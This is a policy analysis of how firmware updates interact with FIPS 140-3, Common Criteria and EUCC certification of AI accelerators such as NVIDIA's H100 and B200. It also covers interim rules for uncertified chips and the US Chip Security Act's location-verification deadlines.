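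NIST or a lab could measure the benefit with modules that have already been through review. It would run a model on each original submission, then count how many of the CMVP's comments the output covered and how many false alarms it contained. A vendor would want strict controls on where the model ran, since the evidence includes unpublished source code and circuit descriptions.

The time saved would depend on when the model was used. In a concurrent evaluation, the vendor and the lab prepare most documents before first silicon arrives, so writing them faster would not bring the certificate forward. After the final chip arrives, each week of work delays the certificate, so a model that helped the lab write its test report or answer the CMVP's comments in days instead of weeks would shorten the certification lag.

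## Keeping the certificate valid when firmware changes

Even if an accelerator is certified when it ships, its certificate covers one firmware version, and the vendor keeps releasing new ones. Judging by the version numbers in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, the company released four firmware packages for its H100 and H200 servers between October 2025 and July 2026. Certification schemes have procedures for adding a new version to an existing certificate. Until the new version is added, the operator may have to choose between the newest firmware and the certified one.

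### How often the firmware changes

A DGX server contains eight GPUs, network cards, power supplies and a management controller that lets operators run the machine remotely. A firmware package can update any of them. The H100's own firmware changed much less often than the packages did. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* (December 2025), *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* (March 2026) and *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* (July 2026) all list it as 96.00.DA.00.0C. The date in a file name suggests that this firmware was finished in July 2025, so the H100 went about a year without a firmware change.

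NVIDIA may have kept the firmware steady because the H100 was going through validation for most of that time, or a GPU that old may need few fixes. Blackwell's firmware changed more. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*, the March 2026 package fixed a fault that made GPUs hang after running continuously for more than 60 days. The July package included security updates for the B200's GPU tray, which holds the server's GPUs, according to Version 26.07.1 of the guide.

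The drivers need security updates too. Dassault Systèmes' *January 2026* (2026) refers to an NVIDIA security bulletin on GPU drivers from that month. In May, OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, warned its members about further driver flaws that might let an attacker gain privileges or run code. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced fixes for management controllers in September 2025. The table lists the security-related updates for H100-class servers and their drivers over 11 months.

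| Date | What NVIDIA updated |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Management controllers in DGX servers and HGX, its multi-GPU boards |
| December 2025 | Bootloader of the server's management controller |
| January 2026 | GPU drivers |
| May 2026 | GPU drivers |
| July 2026 | Secure Boot keys in the server's BIOS |

That makes at least five in under a year, none of them in the firmware stored on the H100. But a driver runs on the host computer and can include GPU firmware. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a boot process in which the driver gives the GPU's security processor the location of the next piece of firmware in system memory, and the security processor checks the firmware's signature before running it. A new driver can therefore change the code running on the GPU even if the firmware stored on the card doesn't change. If that code is inside the certified boundary,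 the vendor has to deal with driver releases as well as firmware packages.

Customers also don't all run the same firmware version. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list H100 firmware from the 96.00.D9 series as supported for one confidential-computing mode, although packages released since December contain a later build. If a certificate names only one build, some customers with a supported setup will be running a different one.

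### What FIPS 140-3 requires after a change

A patched module is not validated, though the original version keeps its validation, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated 4 December 2026). To get the patched version validated, the vendor goes back to a lab, which submits the change to the CMVP. The amount of testing depends on the type of change. The table lists the types that matter most for firmware on an existing chip, from the May 2025 edition of NIST's management manual.

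| Type of change | Required tests | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details or wording | None | Same number and expiry date |
| Code change that does not affect security | Affected requirements, on at least one configuration | Same number and expiry date |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | Affected requirements and a short set of regression tests | Same number and expiry date |
| Replacement of an algorithm that NIST is retiring | Affected requirements and a short set of regression tests | New number, same expiry date |
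| Other security changes below the 30% limit | Affected requirements and all regression tests | New number, five more years |
| Larger changes | Full validation | New number, five more years |

The B200 firmware fix for hanging GPUs would probably count as a change that doesn't affect security. A lab would compare the old and new source code to confirm this, but would not have to repeat the algorithm tests. The vendor still has to follow the procedure because the certificate doesn't list the new version number.

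NIST calls the procedure for vulnerabilities "CVE", after the public catalogue of known flaws. It is lighter than an ordinary update because the module doesn't have to meet most guidance published since its original validation, but the vendor may change only what is necessary to correct the flaw. If NVIDIA fixed a vulnerability in the certified firmware and added a feature in the same release, the lab could not use this procedure. NVIDIA would probably need an ordinary update, which goes through the main queue. A vendor should therefore keep a separate branch of the certified firmware that receives only security fixes.

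Once the CMVP accepts the fix, it normally removes the flawed version from the certificate. Customers who haven't installed the fix by then lose their certified status, although nothing on their machines has changed. The CMVP can make an exception if the module's security policy tells users how to avoid the flaw.

NIST says it expedites vulnerability fixes but gives no typical time. The closest comparison is the full validation of NVIDIA's Vera module, which spent at least 51 days in review, according to sec-certs, and received its certificate 68 days after the review began. A small fix should take less time than that, and two months from the firmware's release to the amended certificate, including the lab's work, is a reasonable guess. Paperwork can take up much of that time. In April 2024, processing the fee added 60 days on average, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*,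 although a lab could start the payment before submitting its report. The fee step has been much quicker in the recent cases. A vendor can also save time by staying with the original lab, since a new one must obtain the old source code and test reports and check that they match the certified module.

Vendors can't use any of these procedures until the original validation is finished. By February 2026, Geomys had shipped version 1.26.0 of its Go module while the CMVP was still reviewing version 1.0.0. Version 1.0.0 was certified in April, about two months after its successor came out. An accelerator vendor that updates its firmware every quarter would likewise have replaced the certified version by the end of a six-month government review.

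### Common Criteria and the European scheme

Under Common Criteria, the vendor sends the certification body an analysis of the changes. If the body considers their effect on the evaluation minor, it publishes a maintenance report that adds the new version, usually with little or no new lab testing. If the effect is major, a lab re-evaluates the product but can reuse its results for the unchanged parts. A change's effect matters more than its size, so a few altered lines in a signature check could be major, while a large new feature outside the evaluated part could be minor.

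The "plus" in DRIVE OS's EAL4+ certificate refers to a flaw-correction procedure, but each corrected version still needs its own maintenance report or re-evaluation.

The European scheme, EUCC, lets a vendor have its patching process evaluated along with the product. Under the EU's 2024 regulation, the vendor can then use this process in three situations. If a patch affects only functions outside the evaluated part, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays as it is. If the patch is a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the lab reviews it and the certification body issues a new version of the certificate. If the patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor can distribute it while the lab re-evaluates the product.

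An EUCC certificate normally lasts at most five years, the same as a full FIPS validation. EUCC's main advantage for an accelerator is that the patching process has already been examined by the time an urgent flaw appears. The lab still has to evaluate the fix, so customers may run the new firmware for some time before a lab has finished checking it.

### Patched or certified

When someone publishes a flaw in certified firmware, an operator can either keep running the certified version with the flaw or install the fix and run an uncertified version. SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier* calls this a "real-world quandary" and warns that recertification could take another two years. That estimate is too pessimistic for a simple security fix in late 2026, given the CVE procedure and the shorter queue, but the operator faces the same choice even if the wait is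 two months.

The problem is also old. *Revalidation in response to CVE* (Deboyser, 2017) describes an industry working group that met monthly after a 2016 conference talk called for a dedicated way to handle security updates under FIPS 140.

Some certified products have turned out to have serious flaws, including Ivanti's network-access products and Infineon's library. A certificate therefore can't replace patching, though these cases don't show how common such flaws are.

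US authorities now mostly favour the patch. NIST strongly recommends installing it and then having the new version validated quickly, but adds that the CMVP has neither the information nor the authority to make this decision for an agency. NIST still counts unvalidated cryptography as no protection, a rule that Vaughan (2024), in *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53*, calls the point to remember. If an agency that runs its own accelerators follows the advice to patch, the patched version will therefore fail to meet NIST's rule until it is validated.

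FedRAMP gives cloud providers clearer instructions. Its January 2025 policy distinguishes an "update stream", which contains the latest patches, validated or not, from a "validated module stream", which contains only validated ones. FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers the update stream when the validated version has a known vulnerability. A provider may still have good reason to keep the validated version, for example if it has already blocked the attack another way. Providers that use update streams must also keep evidence that new major versions go to the CMVP within six months of release.

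FedRAMP kept this approach in its consolidated rules for 2026, which existing services must adopt during 2027. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) says that providers may, should or must use validated modules or their update streams, depending on the service's class. Class D providers must do so, but an update stream is still enough. In October 2026, FedRAMP clarified that new algorithms in an update stream are not covered, because nobody has validated them.

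The 2025 policy describes the two streams in terms of software, but it counts firmware as part of a cryptographic module, so GPU firmware probably qualifies. A provider with H100s could then install a security fix at once and still follow FedRAMP's rules. A provider with only B200s could not rely on this, because the updates must build on a validated module and no Blackwell module appears on the public lists.

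Companies that sell validated software have welcomed the change. *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance* (Coggill, 2025) calls it good news and says that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, already handled its updates this way. The main objection is that a patch can break something the lab had tested. FedRAMP accepts in its policy that FIPS tests may reveal weaknesses in new cryptographic code, and it strongly prefers algorithms that have at least passed NIST's algorithm tests. Vendors can automate those tests and run them for every release, which would catch a faulty encryption routine but not a mistake in how the firmware handles keys.

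### NIAP's rules and hostile owners

NIAP asks for known flaws to be fixed or mitigated, but it has narrowed the list of those that can hold up a product. Under a policy from May 2025, which atsec summarises, a vulnerability is "crucial" if it meets three conditions:

- The evaluated configuration uses the affected component.
- An attacker can exploit the vulnerability remotely.
- It affects cryptography, reveals keys or credentials, bypasses authentication, raises an attacker's privileges or lets the attacker run code.

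The lab searches for vulnerabilities no more than 30 days before NIAP lists the product. If the vendor gets extra time to fix a crucial one, the lab has to test the fix later. If a patch exists, the vendor has to apply it. Otherwise, the vendor can remove or disable the affected function, or tell users how to avoid the problem.

The second condition doesn't suit on-chip governance well. atsec thinks NIAP concentrates on remote attacks because most protection profiles assume that users and administrators are trustworthy. If an accelerator's owner could defeat its licence check by disturbing the supply voltage, the flaw would not be crucial under this definition, though NIAP can still ask for any vulnerability to be fixed. A regulator would have to define crucial flaws to include those that the owner could exploit through local or physical attacks.

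An ordinary customer installs a security fix to keep attackers out, but an owner who wants to get around a licence check may prefer to keep firmware with a flaw that allows it. If the regulator accepted any certified version, that owner could point to a valid certificate until the CMVP removed the flawed version. For governance features, the regulator therefore has a stronger reason than an ordinary buyer to insist on the patched version, even before it is certified.

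NIAP also removes products from its list when their vendors stop supporting them, and investigating problems without supplying updates doesn't count as support. Since accelerators stay in service for five or six years, a vendor would have to keep producing firmware fixes long after it stops selling the chip to stay listed.

### Designing firmware that can change safely

A vendor can make these conflicts rarer by deciding early which code goes inside the certified boundary. Code in permanent memory never gets a new version number, so it can't cause a chip to fall outside what its certificate covers. But the vendor can't fix it either, as Yubico's customers found with their older keys. Permanent code is safest when it is very small, for example just enough to check the signature on the next piece of firmware.

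The cryptographic code can then go into its own firmware component, separate from features that change often, such as power management or support for new number formats. If those features are outside the FIPS boundary and can't alter what happens inside it, the vendor can update them without affecting the certificate. A licence check may also need frequent changes as the rules develop. Keeping it outside the boundary and evaluating it under Common Criteria would stop those changes from affecting the FIPS certificate.

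Using the same compiled code on several products also helps. In an example from NIST's manual, two hardware models share a firmware component, and the vendor changes it in a way that doesn't affect security. If the component compiles to an identical file for both models, the lab has to test only one model. For a vendor selling both a chip and its refresh, this could halve the testing for such changes.

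A separate switch for each security service is also useful. Suppose researchers find a flaw in the function that imports keys, and the operator doesn't need that function. If the operator can turn it off and the security policy explains how, the CMVP may let the old version stay on the certificate. The chip would then remain certified, with the flawed function turned off, while the fix goes through testing.

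A chip should also block downgrades to firmware with a known flaw, at least if the flaw lets an owner get around a rule. NVIDIA's guide for its H100 and H200 servers includes a procedure for forcing a firmware downgrade. This is useful after a faulty update, but it could let an owner bypass a licence check by reinstalling flawed firmware. The drawback of blocking downgrades is that honest operators who install a fix can't go back to the certified version while they wait for the new one to be validated.

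### One year of updates

Suppose a chip starts the year fully patched and certified. The vendor releases new firmware on the first day of February, May, August and November, and the operator installs it the same day. Same-day installation is realistic for one server, since NVIDIA says updating the GPU tray takes about 11 minutes, but a large operator would need longer to stop its jobs and update every server.

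The table gives the number of days in the year when the chip runs firmware that is both the newest and certified. In the middle column, all four releases change the certified code. In the last column, the vendor has kept most features outside the boundary, so only the August release changes the certified code.

| Time from release to amended certificate | Four releases change certified code | One release changes certified code |
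|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 245 days | 335 days |
| 60 days | 125 days | 305 days |
| 90 days | 35 days | 275 days |
| 180 days | 31 days | 212 days |

With a 60-day wait, the February version is certified for 29 days before the May version replaces it. The May and August versions are each certified for 32 days, and the November version for one day. Including the 31 days of January, the total is 125 certified days, about a third of the year. With a 90-day wait, the February version's certificate arrives the day after the May version comes out, so nearly all the certified days are in January.

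Keeping most changes outside the boundary helps more than speeding up the CMVP. If four releases fall inside the boundary, cutting the wait from 60 days to 30 adds 120 certified days. Moving three of those releases outside the boundary adds 180, even if the wait stays at 60 days.

The vendor can also give each version to the lab before releasing it. If the lab starts 30 days before release, customers wait only 30 days for a certificate that takes 60 days to complete. This works well for planned feature releases. For a security fix, the lab could use the few weeks the vendor may have between learning of a flaw and publishing it. But if the vendor held back a finished fix until the certificate was ready, every customer would stay exposed for longer.

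If a release contains no security fixes, an operator can stay on the certified version until the new one is validated, as long as it can tolerate the old version's faults. It could probably avoid the B200's 60-day hang by restarting the machines every month or so. Suppose that only the August release fixes a vulnerability, and the vendor also offers that fix separately for the certified version. The operator then has to choose between patched and certified firmware for only 60 days of the year, even if all four releases change certified code.

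## Deciding what to require of chips that are still waiting

A single revision of the silicon can delay certification, so even a vendor that plans well may have a new accelerator on sale months before its certificate arrives. Buyers and regulators have to decide what to do about the chip in the meantime. If they reject it, customers have to use an older certified part, so certification favours old hardware.

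### Four rules for the same chip

Suppose a vendor starts a 15-month FIPS 140-3 validation three months before a new chip is ready to ship, so the certificate arrives 12 months after the chip is ready. A regulator could choose among four rules:

- **No sale before certification:** the vendor waits the full 12 months.
- **Sale with a deadline:** the vendor can sell at once but must have the certificate within 12 months of the first shipment.
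- **Provisional certificate:** the vendor can sell after a short review while the full validation continues. If the review takes four months, like the French fixed-time evaluations, and starts together with the validation, it delays sales by one month.
- **Certified security block:** the vendor can sell once the block that holds the keys has its own certificate. If the vendor only has to port a certified block, which takes about six months, sales start three months late.

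The table assumes that installed computing power doubles every nine months and that the vendor stops selling the old part when the new one ships.

| Rule | Delay before first sale | Highest share of computing power without a full certificate | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale before certification | 12 months | None | Vendor and buyers |
| Sale with a deadline | None | 60% | Regulator |
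| Provisional certificate | 1 month | 57%, all of it briefly reviewed | Mostly the regulator |
| Certified security block | 3 months | All of it, though every block has a certificate | Vendor at first, then the regulator |

A ban on uncertified sales leaves no gap in coverage, but it is expensive. Rubin earned $20 billion in its first full quarter, so a ban would have postponed nearly $7 billion of revenue for each month of waiting. That would give any vendor a strong reason to start the evaluation before tape-out. Customers would also have 30% less computing power at the end of the wait than they would have had without the ban, if the new chip has twice the computing power of the old one and the vendor sells the same number of chips either way. If every yearly refresh has to wait 12 months, customers are always buying last year's chip. The easiest way around the ban is to get the least demanding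 certificate that satisfies it, such as one for a very small module at level 1.

With a deadline, the regulator carries the risk instead. If a new architecture comes out every 24 months, an average of 17% of installed computing power is uncertified, rising to 60% just before each certificate is issued. A vendor could get a new deadline by launching a refresh shortly before the old one and no longer selling the original part. If it did this every year, it would never need a certificate. The regulator can prevent this by setting the deadline from the architecture's first shipment and blocking the vendor's next launch if the certificate is overdue. Blocking a launch is also fairer than banning chips that customers have already installed.

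A vendor with a provisional certificate has little reason to hurry the full validation, because it can already sell the chip. An expiry date helps. The CMVP allowed two years for its interim certificates, but that would be too long here because it could cover an accelerator's whole sales run, so one year would be better.

If the rule covers only the security block, the vendor may move hard-to-certify parts out of it, including the circuit that enforces a licence. The rule also favours vendors that already have a certified block. A newcomer would wait up to 12 months for its first certificate, while an established competitor would wait three.

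A regulator that must rely on the chip could combine the rules by requiring the block's certificate and a short review before sale, then the full certificate within a year of the first shipment. The two early checks can run at the same time, so sales would start three months late. The full certificate would follow nine months later, and at most half of installed computing power would lack one.

### Rules that already exist

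US federal purchasing effectively bans uncertified products, but only for cryptography. An agency that wants the accelerator itself to encrypt its data can choose the H100, the only accelerator named on NIST's register, but not Blackwell or Rubin. In this case, certification favours an obsolete part. The agency can still use a newer accelerator if another validated module, such as a network card or software on the host computer, does the encryption. Being on NIST's lists of modules in progress does not count as validation.

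The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, will introduce a similar rule for some security chips. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers of tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers will need an outside assessment or a suitable European certificate, such as one under the EUCC, before selling them. Manufacturers of ordinary chips with security functions can do the assessment themselves if they follow harmonised European standards.

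An accelerator would probably avoid the outside assessment. The act classifies products by their core functionality, and a product does not move into the stricter class just because it contains a security chip. A vendor that sells a separate security chip may therefore face a stricter check than one that builds the same circuits into a GPU. Units on the EU market before the December date are exempt from most of the act unless someone substantially modifies them.

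Export rules can also impose conditions without requiring a test of the chip. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing exports of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, according to Lawfare. Exporters must attest, among other things, that their Chinese customers have procedures to keep the chips from the Chinese military. The rules also limit total shipments of each chip to half of its US sales. A regulator could similarly cap sales of chips awaiting certification. If half of the computing power sold during a 12-month wait came from older certified chips, the uncertified share would peak at 30% instead of 60%.

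### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, sets deadlines but does not require certification. It will probably become law soon. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office, which supports the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every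 year for more than half a century.

The Chip Security Act's requirements have loosened since the bill reached the U.S. Congress in May 2025. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. A July draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year. It also changed the wording from chips "outfitted with" security mechanisms to chips "secured by" them, which leaves room for measures outside the chip.

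The most detailed recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered to the House defense bill in June. Congress had not released the final defense package by 4 December, so the deadlines in the table could still change. The dates are based on the act becoming law on 31 December 2026.

| Time after enactment | Date | Step |
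|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Commerce publishes draft regulations |
| 1 year | 31 December 2027 | Every covered chip needs a mechanism when it is exported |
| 2 years | 31 December 2028 | Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms |
| Up to 4 years | 31 December 2030 | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms from that assessment |

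If Commerce used all the time it is allowed, the stronger mechanisms would arrive about two years after Feynman's planned release, when NVIDIA would probably be selling another architecture. Commerce would repeat the assessment each year until the end of 2031, so some improvements could come later.

Commerce can choose from several mechanisms. An auditor could visit the data center regularly, a trustworthy company could attest that all the chips are accounted for, or the chips could respond to location checks over the network. Commerce may also accept other methods that show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

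None of these options requires an accredited lab to test the mechanism. The closest requirement in the text is the later assessment, in which Commerce must study how easily someone could tamper with the stronger methods and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. The assessment would be useful, but it would cover methods in general, not a particular chip with a particular firmware version. Commerce could still add a certification requirement in its regulations.

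The act excludes CPUs, so it would not cover NVIDIA's Vera by itself, even though Vera's security controller already has a FIPS certificate. It also does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

### How a location check works

In a network location check, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the answer takes. An answer within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

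A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive sooner, so they can't make a distant chip appear close. But anyone who extracts the chip's key can put it into a computer near the server and have that computer answer instead. A certificate for the root of trust would provide evidence about how well the chip protects the key, though only weak evidence at FIPS level 2.

### Testing first or deploying first

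Chip makers say the technology is not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But NVIDIA's engineers may be more confident. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled NVIDIA's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

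This is one supporter's memory of private talks, but other evidence supports it. In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centers. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the US to use it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says that delay-based location checks have already run on H100s. These demonstrations show that a check works when the owner cooperates, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work against a smuggler.

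Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act takes effect, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act. The group calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can validate a mechanism at that scale without deploying it. Its objection is a good reply to a demand for global trials, but not for laboratory tests, which need only a few chips.

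Another objection is that location checks could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that flaws in the feature could compromise the systems that use the chips. The concern is reasonable, because any firmware that answers network messages gives attackers something new to probe. But it is a better reason to have a lab examine the firmware than to abandon the feature. An outside review could be finished in the year before the requirement starts, though a full FIPS validation probably could not.

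The best argument for testing first is that governments may give something up in return for a mechanism that doesn't work. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to recommend any changes that would allow exports to more countries if the chips have security mechanisms. If the US loosened its controls because of a location check that smugglers could defeat, it might be worse off than with no check.

Supporters of quick deployment can reply that chips keep shipping during the wait. If installed computing power doubles every nine months, chips sold during a two-year wait would make up 84% of it by the end. Even a weak check would catch careless smugglers. Faisal reports that NVIDIA co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

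Some supporters think the act is too slow. Rehman, who has no legal background, wants Commerce to act well before the deadlines (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Rehman also points out that the act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move hidden chips before the auditors arrive. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without testing any hardware.

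It therefore seems right to deploy simple measures such as audits and software location checks quickly, as long as the government does not rely on them to relax export controls until a lab has tested them. Waiting makes more sense for features that can turn a chip off, such as licence checks. If a location check fails, the regulator gets a false report, but a faulty licence check could shut down an honest customer's data center.

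Chip makers also worry that extra requirements would make their products less competitive. To address this, the text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they burden US competitiveness too heavily and other export powers have not solved the problem. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, which should make the waiver hard to use casually.

### Adding features to chips already sold

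Regulators may also want new features on the millions of accelerators already running. The act's requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An accelerator already abroad would therefore need a mechanism if its owner transferred it to a new user, but perhaps not if it stayed where it was. Chips in the US are exempt.

Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Foster said in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was built into NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The table roughly shows what a vendor could add to a chip like the H100, which has an identity key and checks the signatures on its firmware.

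| Feature | Possible through an update? | What would need new silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and monitoring | Yes, in software | Nothing |
| Signed answers to location checks | Yes, if the firmware can use the identity key | Better physical protection for the key |
| Licence check at start-up | Partly | A check in permanent boot code that old firmware can't bypass |
| Usage reports | Partly, from existing counters | A counter that the firmware can't alter |
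| Resistance to voltage and probing attacks | Very little | Sensors and countermeasures in the circuits or package |

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A vendor could add a licence check to existing chips in firmware, but an owner could avoid it by keeping the old firmware. The vendor could make new drivers incompatible with old firmware, but a smuggled chip would still run with the old drivers. Updates therefore work best on chips whose owners have a reason to install them, such as a service contract or access to new software, and are most likely to miss the smuggled chips that a regulator most wants to find.

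Certification would also favour the older chips. Suppose Commerce required a FIPS certificate for location-check firmware by 31 December 2027, and NVIDIA started work a year earlier. The H100 already has a certificate, so NVIDIA might need only an update, which would take about 12 months and finish just in time. Blackwell and Rubin would need full validations, which would take about 15 months and finish three months late. If NVIDIA waited for the draft regulations in September 2027, the certificates for Blackwell and Rubin would arrive around the end of 2028, a year late. Under a strict ban, NVIDIA could export the H100 during those months but not Blackwell or Rubin. A regulator could avoid this by accepting a short review at first and setting a later date for the full certificate.
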